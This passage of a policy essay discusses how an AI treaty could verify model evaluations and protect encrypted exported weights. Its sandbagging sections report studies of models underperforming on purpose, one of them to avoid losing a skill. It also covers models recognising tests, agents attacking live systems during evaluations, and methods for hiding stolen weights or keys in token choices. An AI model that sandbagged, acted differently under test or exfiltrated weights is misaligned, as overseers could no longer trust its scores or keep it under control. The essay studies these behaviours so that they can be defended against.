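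These measures could help an agreement by giving chipmakers a reason to develop secure keys and tracking systems, as Petrie and colleagues hoped export controls would. They would not show what a chip had computed. They might also make China more suspicious of security features in American chips, since the measures are meant to keep those chips out of China. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had already denounced the plan to add the three measures to the defence bill in July. If Washington later offered the same features as a neutral way to verify an agreement, Chinese negotiators would probably insist on examining the design and making some of the parts themselves.

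## How to require evaluations above a threshold and check them

A compute cap relies on a guess, made before a model exists, about how dangerous it will be. Requiring tests of the finished model can be more precise, because harmless models can go ahead, but the results are harder to verify. For example, a model's score for hacking ability depends on what tools the testers give it, how long they let it work and whether anyone has trained it to score badly.

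### What triggers the duty

Compute is the simplest trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It also applies whatever the developer meant to build, so it can cover models that gain dangerous abilities unplanned. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A requirement that covered only models built for security work would miss models that gain hacking ability this way. But like a cap, a compute trigger becomes outdated as better algorithms let smaller models reach the same ability.

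Negotiators could use capability as the trigger instead. OpenAI's own safety policy does this, treating a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Rival states could argue for months about "many", "hardened" and "novel". A capability trigger is also circular, since somebody has to test the model to learn whether it needs testing. A short screening test for every fairly large model would avoid this problem, with the full set of evaluations reserved for models that score above an agreed level.

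A third possibility is to require full tests when a model is much better than the one before it. Figures from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, show that the effect of such a rule depends heavily on its wording. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 points |
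| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 32 points |

Every score at least doubled, so a trigger set at a doubling would apply on any of these tests, while one set at 30 points would apply on only two. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so a treaty that used only those would have detected no change. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, which suggests that human labels are a poor measure of difficulty for AI models.

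Developers could also stay under a jump trigger by improving in small steps. If each of five successive models is 9 percent better than the one before, none exceeds a 10 percent trigger, yet the fifth is 54 percent better than the model they started from. The rule should therefore compare each model with the last one that went through full testing.

The triggers work better together. Compute can determine which models take the screening test, and a high score or a large jump can then make the remaining evaluations mandatory.

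### Duties in law and in Amodei's plan

Some of these duties already exist within single jurisdictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, found that US state bills and rules abroad share a few measures, including a written safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. The main proposal to go further is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined US legislation on the most advanced models.

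| Text | Models covered | When | Who tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above its compute threshold | Before first release and throughout the model's life | The developer, though the European Commission can run or commission its own tests | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
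| California's SB 53 | Models above its compute threshold, with the fullest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | By the time of release, plus regular summaries of risk from internal use | The developer, which must disclose the role of any outside evaluators | The developer follows its own published framework |
| Amodei's plan | New frontier models | Risk assessment at the start of training and of internal use | Government agencies, outside organisations they license, or both | The government can block release, internal use or training |

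SB 53 works mainly through publicity. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but the law does not let the state block a model for failing a test. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers also publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei said that month that mandatory tests should cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that automates AI research.

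Stanton (2026) describes the five parts of the November plan in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Two are risk assessments and mandatory testing. Another would require every frontier company to give resident evaluators roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would keep AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. It could be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model may help build the next. The last part would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

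Amodei wrote the plan as domestic law and would combine it with strict controls on chip exports to China. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have called for AI legislation, but President Trump could veto it. The plan still matters to a treaty drafter because a state can promise to test its companies' models only if it has a law that makes the companies submit to the tests.

### When the tests run

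A developer can use a new model for internal research for months before releasing it, and a thief can steal it during that time. Tests run only before release come too late to address either risk. The start of internal use is therefore the more important deadline for testing. Amodei's plan is stricter on this point than SB 53, which requires only periodic summaries.

An agreement could also require tests during training, for example each time the compute used on the model doubles. Testers can work on a saved copy while training continues, so the tests need not delay it. These tests give governments some warning before a dangerous ability is fully developed. They also produce a series of scores that helps a verifier judge whether the final score is believable.

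Testers need a guaranteed minimum amount of time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published its own safety documentation for the model on 17 November. Four days may be enough for automated tests, but trials that measure how much a model helps people with laboratory work can last weeks or months. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before using it to do research on making future models more capable. A mandatory wait of the length Amodei has in mind would also leave time for slower tests.

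### Who runs the tests, and what a bad result leads to

The developer knows best how to get good work out of its own model. It wants a high score on a commercial benchmark, so it uses that knowledge, which makes the result more reliable. When a high score brings restrictions, the developer wants a low one, and so does its government if the model gives the country an advantage.

There are few independent testers. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, and private firms such as Irregular do similar work under contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for leaving the hardest parts undeveloped, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessing. It adds that much of this work will fall to policymakers rather than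 the company.

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give its best model to the other's testers. It seems more realistic for each country's own institute to run an agreed set of tests at home, while the other country checks that they were run properly. Both institutes would then need staff who can judge each other's methods, and getting those people in place takes longer than writing the testing requirement into a treaty.

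The agreement should also set out in advance what happens after a dangerous score. The score would bring specific duties, such as stronger protection of the weights, limits on who may use the model, and new tests once the developer has added safeguards. It is not a breach, and the heaviest penalties should be for concealment, because a state that loses the use of a model whenever it honestly reports a dangerous score will look for ways to get lower scores.

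OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it anyway, with tighter safeguards for the public and a more permissive version for vetted security specialists. A treaty could allow models with that rating to be released under such safeguards, or forbid their release. If it doesn't specify which, each government will decide for itself, and the other side will have no standard to hold it to.

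### What the verifier has to establish

Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties in evaluating another country's model. The test must be of the correct model, the procedure must be secure for both parties, and the test itself must be effective. For someone who has to decide whether to believe a reported score, it helps to list four separate claims:

1. The model that took the test is the model in use.
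2. The agreed test ran, in full and under the agreed conditions.
3. The reported score is the one the test produced.
4. The score reflects what the model can do.

Cryptography and secure hardware can go a long way towards proving the first three. They contribute very little to the last.

#### Matching the tested model to the one in use

The company publishes a hash of the model's weights before the test, and the machine running the test confirms that the weights it has loaded match the hash. To check that the company still uses those weights afterwards, the verifier can record the answers leaving the company's data centres with network taps and have trusted machines regenerate a random sample of them with the hashed weights. If an untested model produces 1 percent of the answers, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of that model's answers.

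This covers only places where the verifier has taps. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so well that they cannot leave a data centre, then watching that data centre closely. Otherwise, a secret copy elsewhere would escape the check, as would a secret model that was never tested.

Any change to the weights also gives them a completely different hash, even if the developer only stores them in fewer bits to save money or trains the model a little more to fix a fault. Companies make such changes too often for a full set of tests each time to be practical. The agreement could require a quick test on a random selection of tasks after a small change and full testing after a large one, with the size of a change measured by the compute used to make it.

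Drafters also have to say what "the model" includes. A product consists of weights plus filters that block dangerous requests, instructions hidden from the user, and tools such as a web browser. Someone who steals the weights gets none of the filters, so tests without filters are the right way to measure the harm theft could cause. Tests with the filters on are more relevant to public release. The agreement should therefore require both kinds of test, and the company should publish one hash for the weights and another for the complete system.

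#### Running the test in a sealed environment

The test could then go as follows:

1. The verifier publishes a hash of the test, including the tasks, the scoring program, the number of attempts and the time and tools allowed for each.
2. The company and the verifier load the model and the test, both encrypted, into a sealed machine running a program that both have approved.
3. The machine checks the hashes, runs the test and erases its memory.
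4. It releases the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, and signs the whole statement.

The signature ties one score to one model and one test, so the company cannot attach a weaker model's good result to a stronger model, and the verifier cannot later claim to have used different questions.

A score between 0 and 1,000 carries only about 10 bits, far too little to leak the weights, but a dishonest verifier could still learn something from it by replacing the hacking tasks with questions about the company's training methods or military customers. The company cannot read the test beforehand to rule this out, because it could then prepare the model. Negotiators could use a technique from cryptography called cut-and-choose. The verifier prepares ten versions of the test and publishes a hash of each. The company picks nine at random to open and inspect, and the machine uses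 the tenth. If the verifier hid improper questions in one version, there would be only a 10 percent chance of the machine using it. The verifier would have to write ten times as many questions, and for biological weapons only a few cleared experts could inspect them.

A sealed test that reports only a score also hides how the model went about the task, which is where testers learn much of what they know. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system both sides trust might one day do the evaluating. It could read everything inside the sealed machine and report only what the two states had agreed to share, such as whether the model seemed to be deliberately underperforming. Both states would first have to evaluate that system well enough to trust it, which is itself a hard problem.

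#### Prototypes

Small versions of these mechanisms work. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model inside a trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing creates. The design keeps the model secret from the auditor and the benchmark secret from the developer. Its weakness under a treaty is that an inspected party that owns the machine and can open it could produce a false signature, using physical attacks like those researchers demonstrated in 2025. Running the test in a data centre that the parties guard together would be safer.

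In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs instead of trusted hardware to show that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on a public set of questions. Their method doesn't keep the questions secret from anyone, including the developer.

Anthropic's FlashProve has since reduced the computation such proofs need. At the rate it reached with Llama 4 Maverick, about 110 tokens a second on one H100, proving a test of 1,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each takes about two and a half hours. Tests in which a model works alone on a long task take far longer to prove. The AI Security Institute has allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated cyberattack, and proving that many would take one H100 ten and a half days. A hundred H100s could prove a dozen such attempts in a little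 over a day. A state could afford that, though a frontier model would probably need more. The proof would cover only the model's outputs, so the verifier would still have to control the simulated network that the model was attacking.

### Whether the score reflects the model's ability

An authentic score can still be misleading. Baker and colleagues list verified evaluation results among the goals of their scheme but leave open which tests address the real danger. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the science of evaluation was at an early stage. A model may score below its true ability because the testers did a poor job, because its developer trained it to underperform, or because it recognised the test.

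#### Weak elicitation

Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Testers have to find good instructions, supply suitable tools and allow enough time. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute had several models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If the model's chance of success on each attempt was 30 percent, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have seen only failures about a third of the time and might have concluded that the model could not finish the attack.

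The institute plots progress against the number of tokens spent. This is good practice, because a verifier who sees a score at only one budget learns little about what an attacker with a larger budget could do. The treaty should specify the token budget and the number of attempts, and raise both as computing gets cheaper. It could also offer payment to outside teams that improve on the official score.

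#### Training to the test

Under a treaty that restricts capable models, the concern is mostly that evaluation scores will be too low, since a developer may want its model to fail. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024), in *AI Sandbagging*, showed that it is easy to arrange. They got leading models of the time to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user gave a password.

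Fresh, secret questions make it harder to hide a model's abilities but do not prevent it, because a developer can train the model to fail at a whole subject without knowing the questions. Permanently removing an ability would serve the agreement's purpose, but a verifier cannot use an ordinary test to tell whether the ability has been removed or only hidden. The two cases differ only in how easily the ability comes back.

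Verified training records would help here. If the company has committed to its training data, a program can search that data for examples that teach wrong answers on dangerous subjects. The verifier can also test the copies of the weights saved during training. If an ability grows steadily and then vanishes between two copies, the verifier needs an explanation, which the records for that period should contain.

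#### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. About 11 million cars had the software. An AI model can also detect a test and behave better during it, even if nobody programmed it to.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Those models are well over a year old. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated evaluations, though a model may also notice a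 test without remarking on it.

Recognising a test does harm only if the model then acts differently. In 2024, Apollo Research, a British evaluation group, found that some models would do so to protect themselves. It let models discover a document saying that a high score in arithmetic would lead developers to remove that skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 34 percent. The setting was artificial, and the test showed only that a model could act this way, not that models commonly do. But a treaty that restricts capable models would give them a real reason to score low, and future models will probably read about the treaty in their training data.

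Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by reusing tasks from real customers. If a model is already public, they can also buy access anonymously and mix their tasks in with ordinary traffic. Neither method helps much with a model that only a company's staff can use.

#### Catching a model that holds back

The AI Security Institute tested detection methods in late 2025 in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Reading the models' answers failed because a model that imitates a weaker one well gives similar answers to it. Measuring the models' internal activity seemed more promising but also proved unreliable.

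Further training worked best. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. But models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a higher score did not prove that anyone had cheated.

For a treaty this may not matter much. The verifier mainly wants to know what the model could do in the wrong hands, and somebody who stole the weights could also train it further. The agreement could define the official score as the one after a fixed amount of extra training. This requires access to the weights, which a sealed machine can have without revealing them. It also requires a correct demonstration, and testers may not have one for a task that no human has managed. In addition, the models in the study held back because their trainers had taught them to. A more capable model that held back without being taught to might resist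 the extra training.

Resident evaluators could fill part of this gap, because someone has to give the instructions to train a model to fail, and an evaluator with an employee's access can read internal discussions and question the engineers. But if the state itself directs the deception, it will probably keep its own nationals quiet and foreign evaluators out of the relevant meetings.

### Keeping a test from becoming an attack

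Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it the chance to use them. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation, run with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that, of the 19 actions the institute found, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

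The institute had opened the internet connection so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Irregular had intended to keep its tests offline, but a faulty setup let models reach the internet, according to OpenAI. Both incidents were accidents within friendly countries. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network during a treaty evaluation, the Chinese government could not quickly tell the accident from an attack.

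An agreement that makes tests compulsory should therefore also regulate how testers contain them. The obvious rule is to require a test site that is physically disconnected from outside networks, with copies of useful public software stored inside it. Disconnecting the site makes the test somewhat less realistic and may lower the score, but the parties can allow for this when they set the score that triggers restrictions.

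### An example: Astra and the Zero Energy network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) illustrates the kind of evidence a treaty body would have to work with. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, which contained a weak route for models to find, Zero Energy had none that its builders knew of.

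GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Constantin gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The institute found that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen before in its test networks.

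The result is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. If the attempts are independent, 12 successes out of 12 mean the true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 percent. The institute, an outside tester, thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes test conditions that limit what anyone can infer about attacks on real companies. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security staff watched it or responded. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the model fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had planned, as if an attacker already had a foothold. However, the models had no internet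 access, which made the task harder, and the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

A rival government reading the same report would have further doubts. The institute tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. Hashes would show whether the weights had changed too. Because of the setup error, the test differed slightly from the one its designers had specified. Nobody was trying to cheat, but the sealed machine would still need to check the network's configuration as well as the list of tasks. Other governments would also have to trust a British agency for the score. Britain's allies may accept that, but China would want a signed result from equipment it had examined.

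The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are much weaker evidence than the successes of the Astra models. The institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A model with a success rate of one in 20 has a 54 percent chance of failing 12 times in a row. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 20, testers need 59 straight failures. That many attempts would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, though failed attempts may run longer and cost more. An attacker could make 59 attempts for the same money and, with a success rate of one in 20, would have a 95 percent chance of getting in.

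A treaty clause could build this difference into its terms:

- Each model above the compute threshold makes at least 60 attempts on an agreed network, without safeguards and after a fixed amount of extra training.
- One confirmed success is enough to require the highest agreed protection for the weights, and to bar release until the safeguards have passed a separate test against people trying to get round them.
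- No success in 60 attempts allows release under the ordinary rules, until the model changes substantially or the parties adopt a harder test.
- If the network differs from its agreed specification, a success still counts when the error made the task harder, and the testers repeat the attempts when it made the task easier.

Under the last of these terms, the December result would have led to a repeat, because the error had helped the models. The institute plans something similar for the next version of its evaluation, which will separately test starting from outside the network and starting from an existing foothold.

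The clause would also need a steady supply of new test networks. Zero Energy took five months to build, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. It can no longer distinguish between models that solve it every time, though the institute had expected it to last much longer. The parties would have to pay for several networks in advance, keep them secret from developers on both sides, and agree on their difficulty before either side knew how its own next model would score.

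## How to encrypt exported weights and check that they stay encrypted

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop someone from copying the model. Under the third promise, weights above an agreed threshold may leave the country, or a secure site within it, only if they are encrypted so that no chips except approved ones can read them. The threshold could be an amount of training compute or a dangerous evaluation score. Petrie and colleagues call this arrangement "controlled deployment", meaning that the model runs only on named devices, nobody can extract it, and its safeguards stay on.

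### From the exporter's site to the importer's chips

An export would go as follows:

1. The exporter encrypts the weights with a random key of, say, 256 bits. Without the key the file looks like noise, so it can travel on ordinary hard drives or over the internet.
2. Each receiving chip sends an attestation of its identity and the software it is running.
3. The exporter checks the attestation against its lists of approved chips and programs. If both match, it encrypts the key so that only this chip can recover it, and sends the result.
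4. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. Questions go in and answers come out through a fixed interface, which has no command for reading or changing the weights.
5. The permission expires on a set date. If the exporter doesn't renew it, the chip erases the key.

The exporter has to encrypt the large file of weights only once. Adding another thousand chips takes a thousand short messages, each containing the same key encrypted for a different chip.

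The exporter's control of the key also protects the safeguards. If the importer removes a filter that blocks requests about weapons, the software's hash changes and the exporter withholds the key. The importer also cannot retrain the model unless the approved program allows it. A country that wants to adapt a model to its own language or medical records would have to negotiate for a program that retrains it inside the protected hardware and tests the result.

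Permission has to expire because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip's owner can block any message telling the chip to stop. A shorter term gives the exporter more control but makes the importer more dependent.

These steps are harder for the largest models. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Recent chips have about 190 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone need at least six chips, which also have to encrypt the data they send each other. Current confidential computing is poorly suited to models of that size, and researchers have forged attestations with cheap equipment. An early agreement would therefore also have to put the receiving chips in a guarded building.

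### A bargain between a leading and a trailing state

A trailing state can already use most leading models over the internet, but the developer can read its questions, and the developer's government can cut off its access.

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Kahn (2026) reported that the company disabled both late that night. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic cut off Americans too because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. The department ended the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). A hospital or ministry abroad that depended on either model could not shorten the interruption, which it had done nothing to cause.

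If the trailing state held the encrypted weights in its own territory, it could keep its questions to the model private. In some designs, it could also keep using the model whatever the leading state did later. The leading state would keep the weights secret and the safeguards in place.

Aarne and Petrie explain why a leading state might agree to export encrypted weights. A lead in AI may grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research. A rival that is still militarily strong but expects to fall far behind might act before its position gets worse. Giving the rival secure access to the leading models gives it less reason to act, and the leader could still charge a market price. The rival has reason to ask for access early, while it still has economic and military leverage.

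The devices could in principle enforce the sharing by refusing to run a new model until the other side had received it. Aarne and Petrie consider this technically difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime. They think states would more likely rely on ordinary diplomatic and economic pressure.

#### Access that the exporter cannot withdraw

There are two ways to make access irrevocable. The exporter could issue a permission with no expiry date, or the parties could sign one combination of model and safeguards as always allowed, so the chips would run it even after every other licence had lapsed.

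People may discover what a model can do long after its release. If someone finds a way around the safeguards in the second year, the exporter cannot force the importer to install a fix. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A fixed term of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise, since the importer would have time to arrange an alternative and the exporter would not be bound indefinitely by a mistake.

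Irrevocable access also has limited value. Chips wear out, so the agreement would need a procedure for moving the key to replacements. Models go out of date, and the hardware cannot force the exporter to supply newer ones. A state with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, so sharing a model does not equalise power.

The importer also takes a risk by running a model it cannot inspect. It might suspect that the developer had trained the model to give subtly bad advice to certain users, or to send information back to the exporter. The importer could use network taps it controls to rule out a connection to the exporter. Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out, because a model trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances might pass every test the importer runs before relying on it.

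### Checking that an export is encrypted

Well-encrypted data looks random no matter who holds the key, so an inspector who examines an encrypted weight file cannot tell whether only approved chips can decrypt it or the importer also has a copy of the key. The inspector therefore has to check what happened to the key.

One solution is to create the encryption key inside secure hardware that never reveals it to anyone. A program approved by both sides controls when the key is released. For each release, the program records the public key of the receiving chip, and the verifier compares this record with the registry of approved chips. The program also hashes the weights before encrypting them, which links the exported file to the model that took the required tests.

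The receiving devices would also log everything they send to other devices, as Petrie and colleagues describe. Together, these logs could support a signed statement that a model's weights had gone only to a particular set of devices and that none of those devices had passed them on. A state could use the same logs to show that its civilian models were running only in known civilian data centres and not in secret military ones.

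The exporter would rely mainly on evidence about whether the importer's devices are intact. A third state may worry more that the exporter has secretly given an ally a readable copy of the weights, so it would want to examine the program that releases the keys.

### Checking that no readable copy left another way

A perfect record of one encrypted export doesn't show that the exported weights were the only copy. The developer had readable weights when it trained the model, and it may have backups, earlier versions and copies on the machines that serve its own customers. A spy could steal any of these, or the exporting government could hand one over.

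Aarne and Petrie propose a "logical wall" around a group of trusted devices. The model would train inside the wall, and the devices would block its weights from leaving in readable form. Nobody, including the developer's own engineers, would have a readable file to steal. This needs secure devices at the training site as well as abroad, and such devices do not yet exist at that scale.

Until they do, a verifier can make use of the size of the file. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so:

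time to copy the weights (seconds) = 8 × 10¹² ÷ outgoing speed (bits per second)

| Outgoing speed | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

The limit has to apply to the whole site. If 1,000 racks can each send 100 kilobytes a second, which is the limit that would slow ordinary training, a thief who controlled them all could copy a thousandth of the model from each and have the whole model in under three hours. The thief could also compress the weights. Storing each one in four bits instead of eight halves every transfer time in the table, usually with a small loss of quality.

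A strict limit on outgoing data for the whole site would suit a site that only trains or tests models, but not one that serves millions of customers. To keep a terabyte of weights inside for a year, the site could send out no more than about 32 kilobytes a second, or roughly 10,000 tokens of text. Two racks produce more than that at the average rate for Google's chips.

Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the site needs searches at the door and machines whose drives can't be removed unnoticed.

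#### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A site that serves customers has to send out answers, and a thief who controls its servers can hide the model's weights in those answers. At each step in writing an answer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, the thief can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and reads off the bits. The text looks normal, so a filter that searches for strange characters or unlikely wording will miss it.

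*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect the hidden choices. The software's random numbers come from a short starting number called a seed. If the operator commits to the seed in advance, there is one correct token at each position, and a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Checking takes less computing time than generating because the server processes the finished answer all at once, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput of writing one token by token.

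Rounding again causes the difficulty, because an honest server and the trusted server may pick different tokens when two are almost tied. A careful thief can hide stolen data among these honest mismatches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the amount a thief could send without detection to less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information. For a 1-terabyte model on a server that sends out about that much data each day, theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

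A leak that finishes in minutes, for example from 10,000 servers at once, is over before anyone can act. One that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to stop it. One that takes years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. The method aims to force thieves to choose between being detected and leaking the weights too slowly to matter.

#### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief may never trigger an alarm on any single token, so *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) combines the evidence from many answers.

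Their monitor looks for mismatches where the correct token won by a clear margin, because rounding rarely causes those. It first checks trusted traffic to find how often an honest answer contains at least one, and uses a cautious upper estimate, *q*. Its score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by:

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The monitor chooses λ, the size of its bet, using only earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 5 percent and λ is 4. A mismatch multiplies the score by 4.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If the server is honest and mismatches occur 5 percent of the time, the average factor is exactly 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. If a thief raises the rate to 20 percent, the score typically passes 200 after about 40 answers.

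The alarm sounds when a server's score reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitoring lasts. With another 0.5 percent allowed for a misleading sample of trusted traffic, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. This limit matters for a treaty because a monitor may run for years and each false alarm could become a diplomatic incident. The limit holds only while the kinds of question, the model and the serving software stay the same as during calibration.

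The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different margin. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it on four models with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers each. When a thief didn't know the seed, the monitor raised the alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and it raised no alarms on honest streams.

A thief who knows the seed can choose to hide data only in near-ties, where mismatches are common even without theft. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor always caught this thief at a leak rate of 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the thief, even at 0.030 bits per token, because the mismatches that occur without theft were more often large on that model.

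A leak that small matters more at sites that produce more text. At 0.03 bits per token and a million tokens a second, stealing a terabyte would take over eight years. At the rate Google has reported across all its services, about 185 million tokens a second, it would take about 17 days. To steal at that rate, the thief would have to control every server, and a test longer than 250 answers might catch more, but a very large service needs better protection than a small one.

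#### Protecting the key

These calculations assume that the thief needs to steal the weights themselves. A thief who already has the encrypted file, which may have crossed a border on an ordinary hard drive, needs only the key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that slow leaks can still carry small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits in about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, so no practical limit on outgoing data would prevent the key from leaking.

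The key therefore has to stay in a separate security processor that the software running the model cannot read. The encrypted file is also worth protecting, even though in theory anyone could safely have it, because a thief who steals the key still needs the file to get the weights.

#### Who does the monitoring

Both studies assume that the owner of the weights wants to prevent the leak and has a server it trusts. These assumptions hold for a developer guarding its own site against hackers, but the monitoring doesn't help if the exporting state wants to pass a readable copy to an ally. In that case, the verifier needs taps it controls, as well as inspectors and intelligence.

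The method is also poorly suited to the importer's site because the trusted server has to read the questions and answers, which the importer was promised it could keep private. The parties could put the server inside the same sealed room and let only an alarm signal leave it.

### What encryption cannot prevent

Breaking a training cap requires tampering with hundreds or thousands of chips and keeping them running for weeks, whereas one compromised device may be enough to leak an encrypted exported model. Repairing the device or punishing the thief does not reverse the leak.

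The risk grows with the number of devices. Suppose 10,000 devices abroad can decrypt a model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken into during a year. The chance that at least one is broken into that year is 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for 100 devices. A cautious exporter would start with a few guarded sites, even though this gives the importer less capacity.

The exporter could also divide the weights among chips. If a model needs six chips, each could receive a key for only its own sixth of the file, so a thief would have to break into all six to get the complete weights. This doesn't help much if all six share one enclosure.

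#### Imitation through outputs

The importer can also distil the model by training its own model on the original's answers, which requires no access to the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting abilities from its models in this way.

Private use makes imitation harder to stop. A company that serves a model over the internet can look for accounts that send millions of systematic questions, but under controlled deployment it sees no questions. One rack writing about 6,200 tokens a second would need five years to produce a trillion tokens of training text, while 200 such racks would need nine days.

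The devices could limit the number of tokens they produce in each licence period. An allowance large enough for a country's hospitals and offices would probably also be large enough for someone training a model to imitate the exported one, so this would only slow the copying. Checking the importer's own training is better. If the importer has to commit to its training data, a verifier can search the data for the exported model's answers. A cap on training compute also limits how capable the imitation can be. Encryption therefore works much better in an agreement that also covers training.

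### Models whose weights are public

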